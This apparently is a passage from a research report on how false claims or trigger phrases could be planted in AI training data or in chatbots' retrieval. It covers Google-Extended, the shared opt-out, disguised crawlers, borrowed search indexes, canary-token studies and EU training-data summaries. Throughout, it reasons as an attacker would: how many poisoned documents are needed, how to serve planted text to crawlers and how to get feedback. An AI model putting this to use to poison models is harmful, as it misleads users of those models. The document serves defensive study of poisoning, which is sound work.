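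The direction of the change fits the argument, but these figures are weak evidence that blocking caused it. Only about 3% of the sites in the political sample blocked CCBot in September 2022, so there was little blocking in the first half of the period that could have caused a change. The researchers say they aren't inferring a cause. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because the rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is an increase of 12%, while their discussion gives increases of 54.6% for left-leaning sites and 43.5% for right-leaning sites between the periods before and after 2023.

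However, one of their own tests found no decline in the educational quality of random FineWeb texts. The share of text that scored well rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Whatever its effect on news, blocking hasn't visibly lowered the general quality of the web text that developers download.

Developers can also use older copies of pages that are now blocked. More than a fifth of the text that FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, took from the web before 2024 came from domains that now block CCBot from those pages. That text is still in the old archives, and companies that pay for licences also get some publishers' newer work. Blocking therefore leaves the largest gap in coverage of recent events, at companies without a licence. Their training data would contain fewer reliable reports to contradict a false claim about an event last month than a false claim about 2019.

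Losing half the reliable coverage could help an attacker plant a false claim, because the claim competes with other writing on its subject. A trigger phrase has no such competition, so an attacker would need roughly the same 250 documents with or without the newspapers.

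## Google-Extended: an opt-out with no crawler of its own

A site owner who wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data can block GPTBot. The equivalent for Google is a robots.txt rule for Google-Extended. Google explains in its list of crawlers that Google-Extended has no user agent and that Google's existing crawlers fetch the pages. The rule governs only how Google may use a page after one of those crawlers has saved it.

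Googlebot, the best known of Google's common crawlers, collects pages for Google Search. Google says these crawlers build its search indexes and also crawl for particular products. So the visit that gets the mechanic's sewing-machine notes into search results may also supply them for training Gemini, Google's family of language models.

### What the setting covers

Google-Extended controls two uses of a site's content together: training future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, a service for businesses that build on Google's models, and retrieval for those products, which Google calls grounding. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google documents no way to refuse the training and keep the retrieval. A rule can apply to a whole site or only to certain folders.

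| Use of a page | Does Google-Extended control it? |
|---|---|
| Training future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Yes |
| Retrieval for answers in those products | Yes |
| Inclusion and ranking in Google Search | No |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers within Search | No, they have a separate control |
| Training models for use in Search | No, according to court testimony in 2025 |

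Search Engine Journal quotes Google as saying that Google-Extended affects neither a site's inclusion in Search nor its ranking. AI answers have a separate control, which site owners set in Google's Search Console. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began introducing this control in June 2026. Because the two are separate, a false claim on a site that disallows Google-Extended can still appear in an AI Overview.

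### Opted-out pages in the antitrust case

The last row of the table comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google over its search monopoly. In May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, testified at the remedies hearings. Bloomberg reported that a government lawyer asked him whether the search division could take a Gemini model and train it on data that publishers had withheld from AI training, and Collins agreed that it could, for use in search. His answer doesn't establish how much the division had done this. The testimony also predates the control in Search Console, so it may not describe Google's current practice.

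Bloomberg also reported that, according to an internal document shown in court, removing opted-out material had cut a collection from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. The collection was tiny compared with Olmo 3's final mix, so it was presumably a small part of Gemini's data. But the proportion removed was far higher than the proportion of popular websites that block GPTBot. If none of the removed text was planted, halving the collection would double the planted share. A model trained for Search could have used the whole collection, so its planted share would not have risen. Opt-outs by careful publishers may therefore leave the Gemini apps more exposed to poisoning than Google's own search answers.

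### What a visit from Google reveals

Google lists three ways to recognise its crawlers, by user agent, IP address, and the hostname registered for that address, so a site owner can be nearly certain that a visitor is from Google. None of these shows how Google will use the page. If the mechanic's log has 40 visits from Googlebot in a month, Google may have used all 40 copies only for its search index, or it may also have used one of them for training. Disallowing Google-Extended wouldn't change her log, because Googlebot would still visit.

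An attacker who owns a site therefore learns less from a Googlebot visit than from a GPTBot visit, which at least shows that OpenAI fetched the page with its training crawler. Google doesn't tell sites which of their URLs it took for training, and according to PPC Land's *cloudflare blocks opaque ai crawlers from sites that disallow training*, neither does any other major operator.

If a distinctive sentence from the page turns up in Google's search results, Google has a copy of the page. OpenAI and Anthropic provide no comparable sign. Anyone can run this search, including someone who left the sentence in a comment on another person's blog and can't see that blog's logs. Google stopped offering cached copies to the public in 2024, so people can't open the stored page as they can with Common Crawl. The search result also doesn't show that Google trained on the page.

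Googlebot's double role also limits selective serving, because a site can't show one page to Google's search crawler and another to its training crawler when they are the same crawler. Text written for Gemini would also enter the search index, where strangers might find it. Google's spam policies forbid cloaking, which means showing its crawler different content from what readers see, and Google may demote or remove sites that do it. Spammers cloak pages anyway, but an attacker who got caught could lose both the search traffic and the only public sign that Google held the page.

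Googlebot's double role also makes it hard for honest sites to refuse training by blocking the crawler. Fox warns that Cloudflare customers who block AI training also stop Googlebot from crawling for search. Cloudflare offers another setting that signals a site's objection to training but still lets the crawler in. Sites that use it depend on Google to keep their pages out of its training data.

### How Google finds and filters pages

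Google's search crawler finds pages through links and sitemaps. Google says its crawlers stop reading a file after 15 megabytes by default, and that it aims to crawl as many of a site's pages as it can on each visit without overloading the server. Common Crawl's CCBot limits how much it takes from each site, so a new page on an obscure site probably has a better chance of reaching Google than of reaching Common Crawl.

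Google doesn't publish how it selects pages from this collection to train Gemini, or when it copies them. An attacker would have to leave the page up, as with GPTBot, and hope that the copy Google uses contains the planted text.

Even less is publicly known about whether the signals Google uses to judge pages for Search also filter Gemini's training data. The one clear precedent is Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. In 2021, DeepMind researchers led by Jack Rae reported removing explicit pages from its web training text with SafeSearch, the filter Google built for its search results. Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling in the antitrust case described FastSearch, which uses search-ranking signals to choose pages when Gemini looks something up. FastSearch concerns retrieval rather than training, and neither source shows that ranking or spam scores decide which pages current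 Gemini models train on.

Google has spent decades learning to recognise spam and probably uses that knowledge to filter training data, though this is an inference. If so, its filters would be harder to beat than Olmo 3's, which rely mostly on the text on the page. Search ranking also depends on who links to a site, which an attacker can't change by writing better text. An attacker's comment on a respected site might still benefit from the site's reputation, just as comments in the HalfLife study benefited from the writing above them.

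Such a filter would also give the attacker better feedback. Search rankings are public, so a high ranking would suggest that a page had a good chance of passing the filter. If Google keeps the two systems separate, the attacker can't infer anything about training from a page's ranking.

This route mainly reaches one developer, Google. Other companies also use Google's index, but for retrieval rather than training. An attacker who wanted only Gemini to learn a claim could put it on an ordinary public page, but any other crawler that found the page could collect it too.

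### One rule for several companies

Google-Extended lets a site refuse AI training while still allowing crawling, but only for Google. For years, a site that objected to AI training in general had to write a rule for each company and watch for new ones. A document published by the RFC Editor, which issues the internet's technical standards, also points out that a site states its wishes when a crawler arrives, but the crawler's operator may have several uses for what it collects.

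On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would support the shared opt-out that Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had drafted. If the mechanic wanted to keep her site out of AI training except for a folder of free sewing patterns, she would add these lines to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /free-patterns/
```

The first line, which normally names a crawler, here names a use, and no crawler has that name. The second line states an objection for the whole site. The third makes an exception, which takes precedence because its matching path is longer. Existing software can read the lines because the draft adds no new commands or grammar to robots.txt.

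Under this scheme, a general rule for all crawlers doesn't count as an objection to training, and a site that adds nothing has stated no preference. Sasson notes that no robots.txt file stated such a preference when the draft came out. A site that adds nothing would still rely on its older rules for individual crawlers.

Eight days before the announcement, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on a Google video explaining that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content. The new lines cover only how content is used. They are voluntary, and their start dates differ.

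| Company | When it plans to honour the shared opt-out |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | No date given, but work had begun by 30 October 2026 |

These dates come from the companies' statements, collected in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Search Engine World reports that Anthropic already honours the signal, which may overstate Kelley's remark that the company had "started implementing support".

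The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Cooper notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than a thousand a year. She argues that Kelley's draft could still become the standard in practice because the largest search and AI companies have promised to follow it. She also criticises the draft for offering no equivalent choice about search.

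The companies will apply the signal differently through their own controls. In a post quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google says it will treat the shared opt-out as a disallow rule for Google-Extended, unless the site already has a rule for Google-Extended. So at Google, refusing training will also remove a page from retrieval in the Gemini apps. Microsoft is adding a separate setting for retrieval. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler rules will continue to apply, but it hasn't explained which rule takes precedence if a site allows GPTBot and objects to training.

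A site could also use the shared lines to refuse everyone and then make an exception for Google-Extended. Its text would be available to train Gemini but not the other participating companies' models, and it wouldn't have to show any crawler a different page. Anyone could see these rules in the site's robots.txt.

For most sites, though, the shared signal should make the companies' training data more alike. Cui and colleagues found that sites that prohibit AI training in their terms have blocked GPTBot far more often than Anthropic's crawler. One rule would cover both, so an attacker choosing where to leave comments would find fewer sites that are closed to one company and open to another.

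### When logs no longer show who obeys

If a site disallows GPTBot today and GPTBot stops visiting, the owner can see in the server log that OpenAI has complied. Liu and colleagues tested crawlers this way. The shared signal doesn't prohibit crawling, so a training crawler can comply with it and still request the page, as Sasson explains. A crawler that collected only training data would have little reason to request the page, but OpenAI sometimes uses one crawl for both training and search.

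A site's owner will therefore no longer be able to tell from visits in the log whether a company has ignored their wishes. Looking for the site's text in finished models, as Cui and colleagues did, wouldn't answer that question conclusively either.

An attacker who owns a site loses little, since he has no reason to opt out and can interpret his log as before. An attacker who leaves comments on other people's sites never had access to their logs, but he can read their robots.txt files, where a single entry now shows which pages several companies have promised not to train on.

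## Undisclosed crawlers and borrowed search indexes

A site owner who sees a Googlebot visit in the server log knows that Google has the page. But some companies disguise their crawlers as ordinary browsers, and some read pages through another company's search engine without visiting the site, so the owner cannot tell from the log who obtained the text. To find out, Seiden and colleagues gave every visitor a different version of a page and then asked chatbots about its content.

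### Tracing an answer back to a visitor

The method uses canary tokens, which are made-up details that differ for each visitor and so show who read a page. Suppose a site describes a painter who doesn't exist. It shows a visitor that calls itself Googlebot and comes from Google's network a version in which she was born in Harrowmouth and studied at Linden College. It shows a visitor that calls itself Chrome and comes from a rented cloud server a version in which she was born in East Tilbrook and studied at Marsh College. If a chatbot later gives the Harrowmouth and Linden details, its text came from Google's copy.

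Seiden and colleagues built 20 such sites about invented people and companies, each with ten details that varied by visitor. They treated two visits as coming from the same visitor if the user agent and network matched, so a returning crawler always got the same version. They submitted the sites to the search engines Google, Bing and Brave and waited two months. In March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots to search the web for each person or company. They then asked about variant websites and discrepancies, in case the chatbot had access to a second copy.

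A chatbot that invents an answer might match a token by luck, so the researchers required at least two tokens from the same visitor. They estimated the odds of a coincidence at about one in a thousand for one token and one in a million for two. Those odds apply to a visitor chosen in advance, but the average site had 592 different visitors, and a lucky guess could match any of them. The smallest pool of possible values had 4,761 entries. A random guess from that pool would match some visitor's token about 12% of the time (592/4,761), and a second guess would match the same visitor's token once in 4,761 tries. Requiring the second token therefore reduces the chance of a false match from about 12% to about one in 38,000.

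Chatbots don't guess at random, though, and some values, such as years, appear in many kinds of answers. So the researchers discarded matches on numbers, on tokens that two visitors had both received by accident, and on short names contained in longer ones. This removed 928 of the 2,325 tokens they found in the first round.

### Whose copies the chatbots had read

The researchers traced 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing about the sites.

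| Who had received the text | Chatbots that repeated it | Publicly documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search crawler | Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 | Only for Gemini |
| Brave's search crawler | Claude, Venice, Vibe | Yes |
| Bing's search crawler | Copilot | Yes |
| The company's own named crawler | ChatGPT, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity | Yes |
| A visitor that looked like a browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar | No |

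In the first round, ten chatbots repeated text that only a search engine's crawler had received. Gemini and Copilot relied on their own companies' search engines, but the other eight relied on another company's. Step-3, from the Chinese company StepFun, did the same in a later round.

Another crawler calling itself Googlebot could have produced the same result, so the researchers checked where the visits came from. Every time a chatbot repeated the version of a page served to Googlebot, that version had gone to Google's own network. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were reading Google's search results rather than the sites themselves.

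Some of these links have far more evidence than others. Qwen, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeated 103 of Google's tokens, from all 20 sites. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, repeated 50 of Google's tokens and another 129 that had gone to an apparent Chrome browser. Reka's link to Google rests on only three tokens from the first round, although the link appeared again later.

A company's list of crawlers may reveal little about what its chatbot reads. Anthropic documents its own search crawler, but all the tokens traced to Claude had gone to Brave's crawler.

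This also complicates some earlier evidence about robots.txt. In May 2024, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices or rankings on each of five sites that barred its ChatGPT-User bot. ChatGPT got between 36% and 60% right, depending on the site, which they took as proof that the bot had visited the sites anyway. But a chatbot could have found some of those answers in a search engine's copy. Their other test is stronger evidence. They asked ChatGPT to summarise a forbidden page on their own server, and saw ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and then fetch the page regardless.

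### How quickly text arrives, and how long it stays

After the first round, Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and added a ban on all bots to the robots.txt of the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Excluding doubtful matches, the chatbots repeated about 70 tokens per site at first. After two weeks, they still repeated about 28 per offline site and about 65 per site with the ban.

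The ban came after search engines had stored the pages, so this doesn't show that crawlers ignored it. Two chatbots, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova, returned nothing from the offline sites but kept repeating text from the sites that banned crawlers. That would fit a program that fetches pages in real time and disregards robots.txt, but the researchers caution that other explanations are possible. Only Duck.ai, run by the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped repeating text both from the offline sites and from those that banned crawlers.

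A false claim can therefore stay in chatbots' answers for at least two weeks after its page has gone. It can also appear there within a day, as Germain's hot dog hoax showed in February 2026. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account, in which he wrote the article in 20 minutes. Some answers included a warning that it might be a joke, so he added a line to deny that it was satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots retrieved the article rather than learning it in training.

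Corrections can spread just as fast. Less than four hours after Schneier published his post, a reader commented that Grok's output now explained the hoax and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered it.

### Disguised crawling and the companies' replies

The best-known accusation of disguised crawling is against Perplexity. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025), Corral, Singhal and colleagues described a test in which Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Perplexity still described the sites' contents in detail when asked about them.

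Perplexity might have done so through a visitor that appeared in the logs when Cloudflare blocked the declared crawler. The visitor claimed to be Chrome on a Mac, used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and kept changing addresses and networks. Cloudflare estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling after reading robots.txt.

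According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for other people's traffic, which came from BrowserBase, a service that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, about 1% of Cloudflare's figure. This is a serious objection to the volume estimate but a weaker one to the test. No search engine had a copy of the test sites, so somebody must have fetched the pages for Perplexity, and Perplexity admits to sending some requests through BrowserBase.

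Crawlers other than Perplexity's also disregard robots.txt. Liu and colleagues observed 23 third-party crawlers, and 20 never requested the file.

Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court, accuses Perplexity of obtaining text through a borrowed index. Reddit sells access to its posts to companies including Google and OpenAI. To find out how Perplexity was getting them without a licence, Reddit ran a canary test, publishing a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. According to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*, the post's content appeared in Perplexity's answers within a few hours. This result is consistent with Perplexity's repetition of tokens from Google's copies in 2026.

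Reddit's complaint also alleges that three data-collection firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, disguised their programs as human users and copied Google's results pages. According to Reddit, they copied almost three billion pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer. If this is right, a Reddit post could reach a chatbot through Google and then a reseller, and only Googlebot would appear in Reddit's logs.

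Perplexity called the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI and said it would fight for access to public knowledge, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. A judge let most of the case go ahead on 31 July 2026, Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported. The ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

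Google has also sued SerpApi, with less success so far. A judge dismissed the suit in July but allowed Google to file again (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). Google refiled in August with new material about the content it licenses (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). If Google or Reddit wins, AI companies may find it harder to use a search engine's copies without its permission.

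### What it would take to detect training

All these cases concern retrieval, which people often confuse with training. Law360 describes the Reddit material as data for training Perplexity's models, but the complaint refers to an "answer engine", and PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* quotes the company as saying it "does not train AI models on content". None of this evidence shows a company collecting training data while disguising its identity.

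The canary study has the same limit. It measured what chatbots looked up, not what their models had learned. The sites had been online for only two months, and the questions told the chatbots to search. In the first round, ChatGPT repeated nothing traced to GPTBot, and Claude repeated nothing traced to ClaudeBot.

Seiden and colleagues suggest running the method for longer and on a larger scale to study training. The sites would have to stay up until new models came out, possibly for years. The researchers would then have to question each model with web search turned off, and the model would have to reproduce the invented fact from its training.

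The main difficulty is getting a model to remember a fact, because its crawler would probably have to find that fact on many pages, worded differently enough to get past deduplication. Suppose a model needed 20 such pages (an invented figure). If one page in twenty survived filtering, as with Olmo 3, the researchers would have to get about 400 pages crawled for every crawler they wanted to trace.

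A crawler that keeps changing its user agent would make this even harder. The tokens that Kimi repeated had gone to 21 different browser-like user agents, each on a single site. The test gives every new user agent a new set of facts, so no fact would appear often enough for a model to learn it.

The researchers would also need to guard against chance matches. For each fact, they could write a thousand equally plausible versions, publish one and keep the other 999 secret. A model that had never trained on the page should favour the published version about once in a thousand tries. The researchers would also have to keep the facts out of their own chatbot conversations, since some companies train on these. Seiden and colleagues turned off chat history and training wherever they could, and release the full set of sites only to researchers who ask.

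Even a clear result might not show why a company collected a page. Meta's documentation names one agent for pages its assistant fetches for users, but Liu and colleagues found that Meta used other agents, including Meta-ExternalAgent, both to fetch those pages and to collect training data.

Some recent work does detect training on marked text. To test for memorisation, Cui and colleagues used ordinary sentences from news sites as markers, giving a model one sentence from an article and checking whether it could produce the next. The method raised no false alarms on an open model whose training data is public. For closed models, they had to use a different prompt, which listed words from the correct answer and told the model to include them. A model that only has to put given words in order may get close to a sentence it has never seen, so the 382 matches they reported for closed models are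 weaker evidence of training than they seem. Using an invented fact as the marker avoids this problem because the question need not contain any of the answer.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a method closer to what a training test would need, in which owners add canaries to their documents so that a model trained on them responds to certain questions in a distinctive way. The owner designs the trace that the test looks for, whereas ordinary tests for training data look for faint traces of text that was not designed to leave any. The owner can also limit the test's false alarm rate in advance.

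The researchers ran 36,000 trials, varying the amount of marked text, the size of the model and the developer's countermeasures. When they paraphrased all the marked text, the test still scored above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given one model trained on the text and one that wasn't, the test would identify the trained one more than 86% of the time.

The canaries that survived paraphrasing steered the model towards a topic rather than relying on exact wording. The HalfLife study found much the same with poisoned text, where rewriting removed most trigger phrases but left most opinions in place. Text with a hidden mark that changes a model's behaviour is a harmless kind of poison, so a technique that helps an author prove misuse could also show an attacker that an attack had worked. But the researchers chose how much marked text went into the training data, while in a real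 crawl the text's owner would not know how much had got through.

### The five questions for a crawler with no name

An unnamed training crawler and a borrowed search index both hide who is reading a page, but they leave an attacker in very different positions. The table compares them on the same questions used for every entry point.

| | Unnamed crawler collecting training data | Borrowed search index used for retrieval |
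|---|---|---|
| What decides which pages it takes? | Unknown | The search engine's rules, then the user's question |
| When does it take them? | Unknown | Often within hours or days |
| What filtering follows? | Unknown | The search engine's spam filters and ranking, then the chatbot's own choice of sources |
| What feedback does an outsider get? | A log entry that could be anyone's | The chatbot's answers |
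| How many developers does it reach? | One, or every customer of a reseller | Every company that uses the index |

Seiden and colleagues' sites had almost no real readers, yet together they drew 4,042 different visitors under 2,765 user agents. An attacker searching the logs of such sites for one company's unnamed crawler would find hundreds of candidates on each site and have no way to tell which of them collected text for training.

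When a chatbot uses a borrowed search index, anyone can ask it about a planted claim and see whether it repeats the claim. This gives the quickest feedback of any route so far, though it is the only route that doesn't change a model. If the chatbot repeats the claim, the attacker can infer that the search engine kept the page. That could be a weak sign that a training pipeline might keep it too, but nobody has tested whether the two are correlated.

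A crawler disguised as a browser defeats simple selective serving. If a site shows planted text only to visitors that identify themselves as GPTBot, a crawler that looks like Chrome will get the clean page. To reach that crawler, the attacker would also have to show the text to ordinary readers, any of whom might report it.

A company loses this protection if its chatbot also uses someone else's search index. Seiden and colleagues served text only to Googlebot, and it appeared in responses from six other companies' chatbots. Google's index therefore works somewhat like Common Crawl, but for retrieval instead of training.

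### Seeing through the disguise

A program can easily change its user agent, but it can still be identified in other ways. When it opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list differ between programs. A site can also run a small script that records details such as fonts, plug-ins and screen size.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche et al., 2026) applied these signals to six AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser on a user's behalf. The researchers built nine test sites with different defences against bots and recorded nearly 1,400 visits by the agents, older scraping tools and people. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when running one of Anthropic's models. But by combining all the signals, the researchers could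 tell all six agents from human visitors and from each other.

ChatGPT's agent was the easiest to recognise because it opened every visit with the same message, which no other tool sent. Claude for Chrome runs inside the user's own browser and sent the same messages as a person using Chrome, so the researchers needed the browser details to identify it. Agents could also be recognised when they changed networks. One agent's visits came from 35 different networks, but nearly all opened with the same message.

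Agents with a "stealth" mode were often easier to detect when it was on, because its changes to the browser were inconsistent with each other. The user agents in the canary study contain similar mistakes. Two of Kimi's listed "Windows NT 11.0", although browsers on Windows 11 still report version 10.0. The apparent browser behind one of ERNIE's copies had a user agent for a version of Chrome from 2016.

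It is easier to tell from these signals that a visitor is automated than to tell who sent it. Fayolle and colleagues had labelled examples of each tool because they ran the tools themselves, but an outsider has none for a company's secret training crawler. A canary test could supply a labelled example of a retrieval crawler by linking a visitor to a particular chatbot, but it would not show whether the company used the same software to collect training data.

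*What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) analyses a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill defines a stealth bot as one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose before it accesses a site, and the purposes it lists include training and retrieval. It would prohibit using such bots in ways likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would separately prohibit disguising a bot as a human for use with a generative AI model. The bill was still in committee in September and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

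*"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that such bills would do more harm than the crawlers. Brown gives the example of researchers who check whether a shop charges different people different prices. If their program had to announce the study, the shop could change what it showed them.

The bill's ban on posing as a human would probably also prohibit developers from disguising a crawler as a human visitor to check whether a site serves different content to crawlers. Its disclosure rule would let attackers identify which visitors to their sites were collecting training data.

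## The EU training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This requirement covers free, openly released models as well as commercial ones. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but they are public, so an attacker can read them too.

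### What companies must state

Companies must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A company that runs its own crawlers must name them and explain their purpose and how they treat robots.txt, paywalls and CAPTCHAs. It must also give the first and last month of collection and describe the kinds of site it crawled.

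The most demanding item requires a company to list the top 10% of all the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that trained on text from 30 million domains (an invented figure) would have to list three million.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. One could also read the rule as covering only the domains that together supply a tenth of the content, which might be a few very large sites. But the version for small companies refers to 5% "of all domain names", which suggests that the reading with the longer list is correct.

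The form asks for less about other sources.

| Source | What the company must state |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
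| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text. The Commission cites Common Crawl snapshots as an example of a public dataset. A company that used only part of a large dataset must explain in general terms how it chose that part.

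Companies don't have to disclose how much of their training data came from each source. They give the total size in one of three bands, the highest for text being "more than 10 trillion tokens". They must describe how they remove illegal content, but they don't have to explain how they select data to make a model more capable, which includes most quality filtering. Retrieval is also outside the compulsory part of the form, so a company needn't mention whose search index its chatbot uses.

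### Dates and enforcement

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces it, could not act on breaches until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the duty began. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

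An amendment to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models still started on 2 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent companies its first formal questions three weeks later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the questions covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, didn't say which companies had received them.

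Most developers waited until the deadline. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* noted that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and also lists 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but don't.

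### Three summaries side by side

The table compares OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 with Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to Google's list of crawlers |
| Collection period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | No start date; "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |
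| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Four sectors, such as education and law |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
| Unlicensed private datasets | No subjects given | No subjects given | Education, scientific reasoning, mathematics |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it | Gemini chats and other Google products |
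| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Kinds of model, some unreleased | Gemini 3 models, possibly also internal ones |
| Other sources | Work by OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals | Physical texts | Data from Google's operations and workforce |

None of the three gives the list of domains. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say which of Common Crawl's archives they used, so nobody can look up which pages were available to them. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the companies behind the 39 summaries it examined had listed the websites they crawled, and that Mistral, a French developer, had not named its crawler.

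Comparing one company's successive summaries doesn't help much either. OpenAI uses the same sentence to describe its private datasets in its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, changing only the model's name.

The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ and D+, Opus 5's got C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ and C. The lab's evaluation of Anthropic's summary, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), accepts the description of ClaudeBot but finds too little about what ClaudeBot collected. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a detailed but false answer could still score well.

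Smaller developers often disclose more. The Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus received grades of A and A+. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that Meta and xAI used every category of data source, including their own crawlers, while Apertus was trained only on public datasets and its developers ran no crawler.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. It also requires a high-level summary of training data, including the datasets' sources or owners and the period of collection. But it has no official form and no threshold for listing domains, so companies have even more room to be vague. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, modelrepublic ran Anthropic's Californian disclosure through an AI-text detector, which labelled it entirely AI-generated. The file's title also still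 included the word "DRAFT". These details may suggest that little effort went into the disclosure, though they don't make it wrong.

### What the summaries add for an attacker

An attacker targeting OpenAI or Anthropic can already find the names of their crawlers in the companies' documentation. OpenAI's documentation also states that the company may train on pages from its search crawler, which the summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention.

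The summaries confirm that both companies use Common Crawl. OpenAI lists it as a large dataset, so if the company applied the definition correctly, Common Crawl supplied more than 3% of the text from public datasets. The true share could be 4% or 90%, and public datasets might be a small part of all the training data. An attacker can learn from the summaries that a page in the archive could be used to train GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but not how likely that is.

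The size band gives a rough idea of how much text an attacker would have to plant when an attack depends on the poison's share of the training data. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The lowest dose in the HalfLife training experiments, 0.001%, would therefore be at least 100 million tokens. That is about 1.7 million comments of 60 tokens each, all of which would have to survive filtering.

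Apertus's fuller summary is more informative about entry points. An attacker who reads it can rule out a private crawler and concentrate on public datasets. But other developers can download those datasets too, so knowing the entry point doesn't make the attack more selective.

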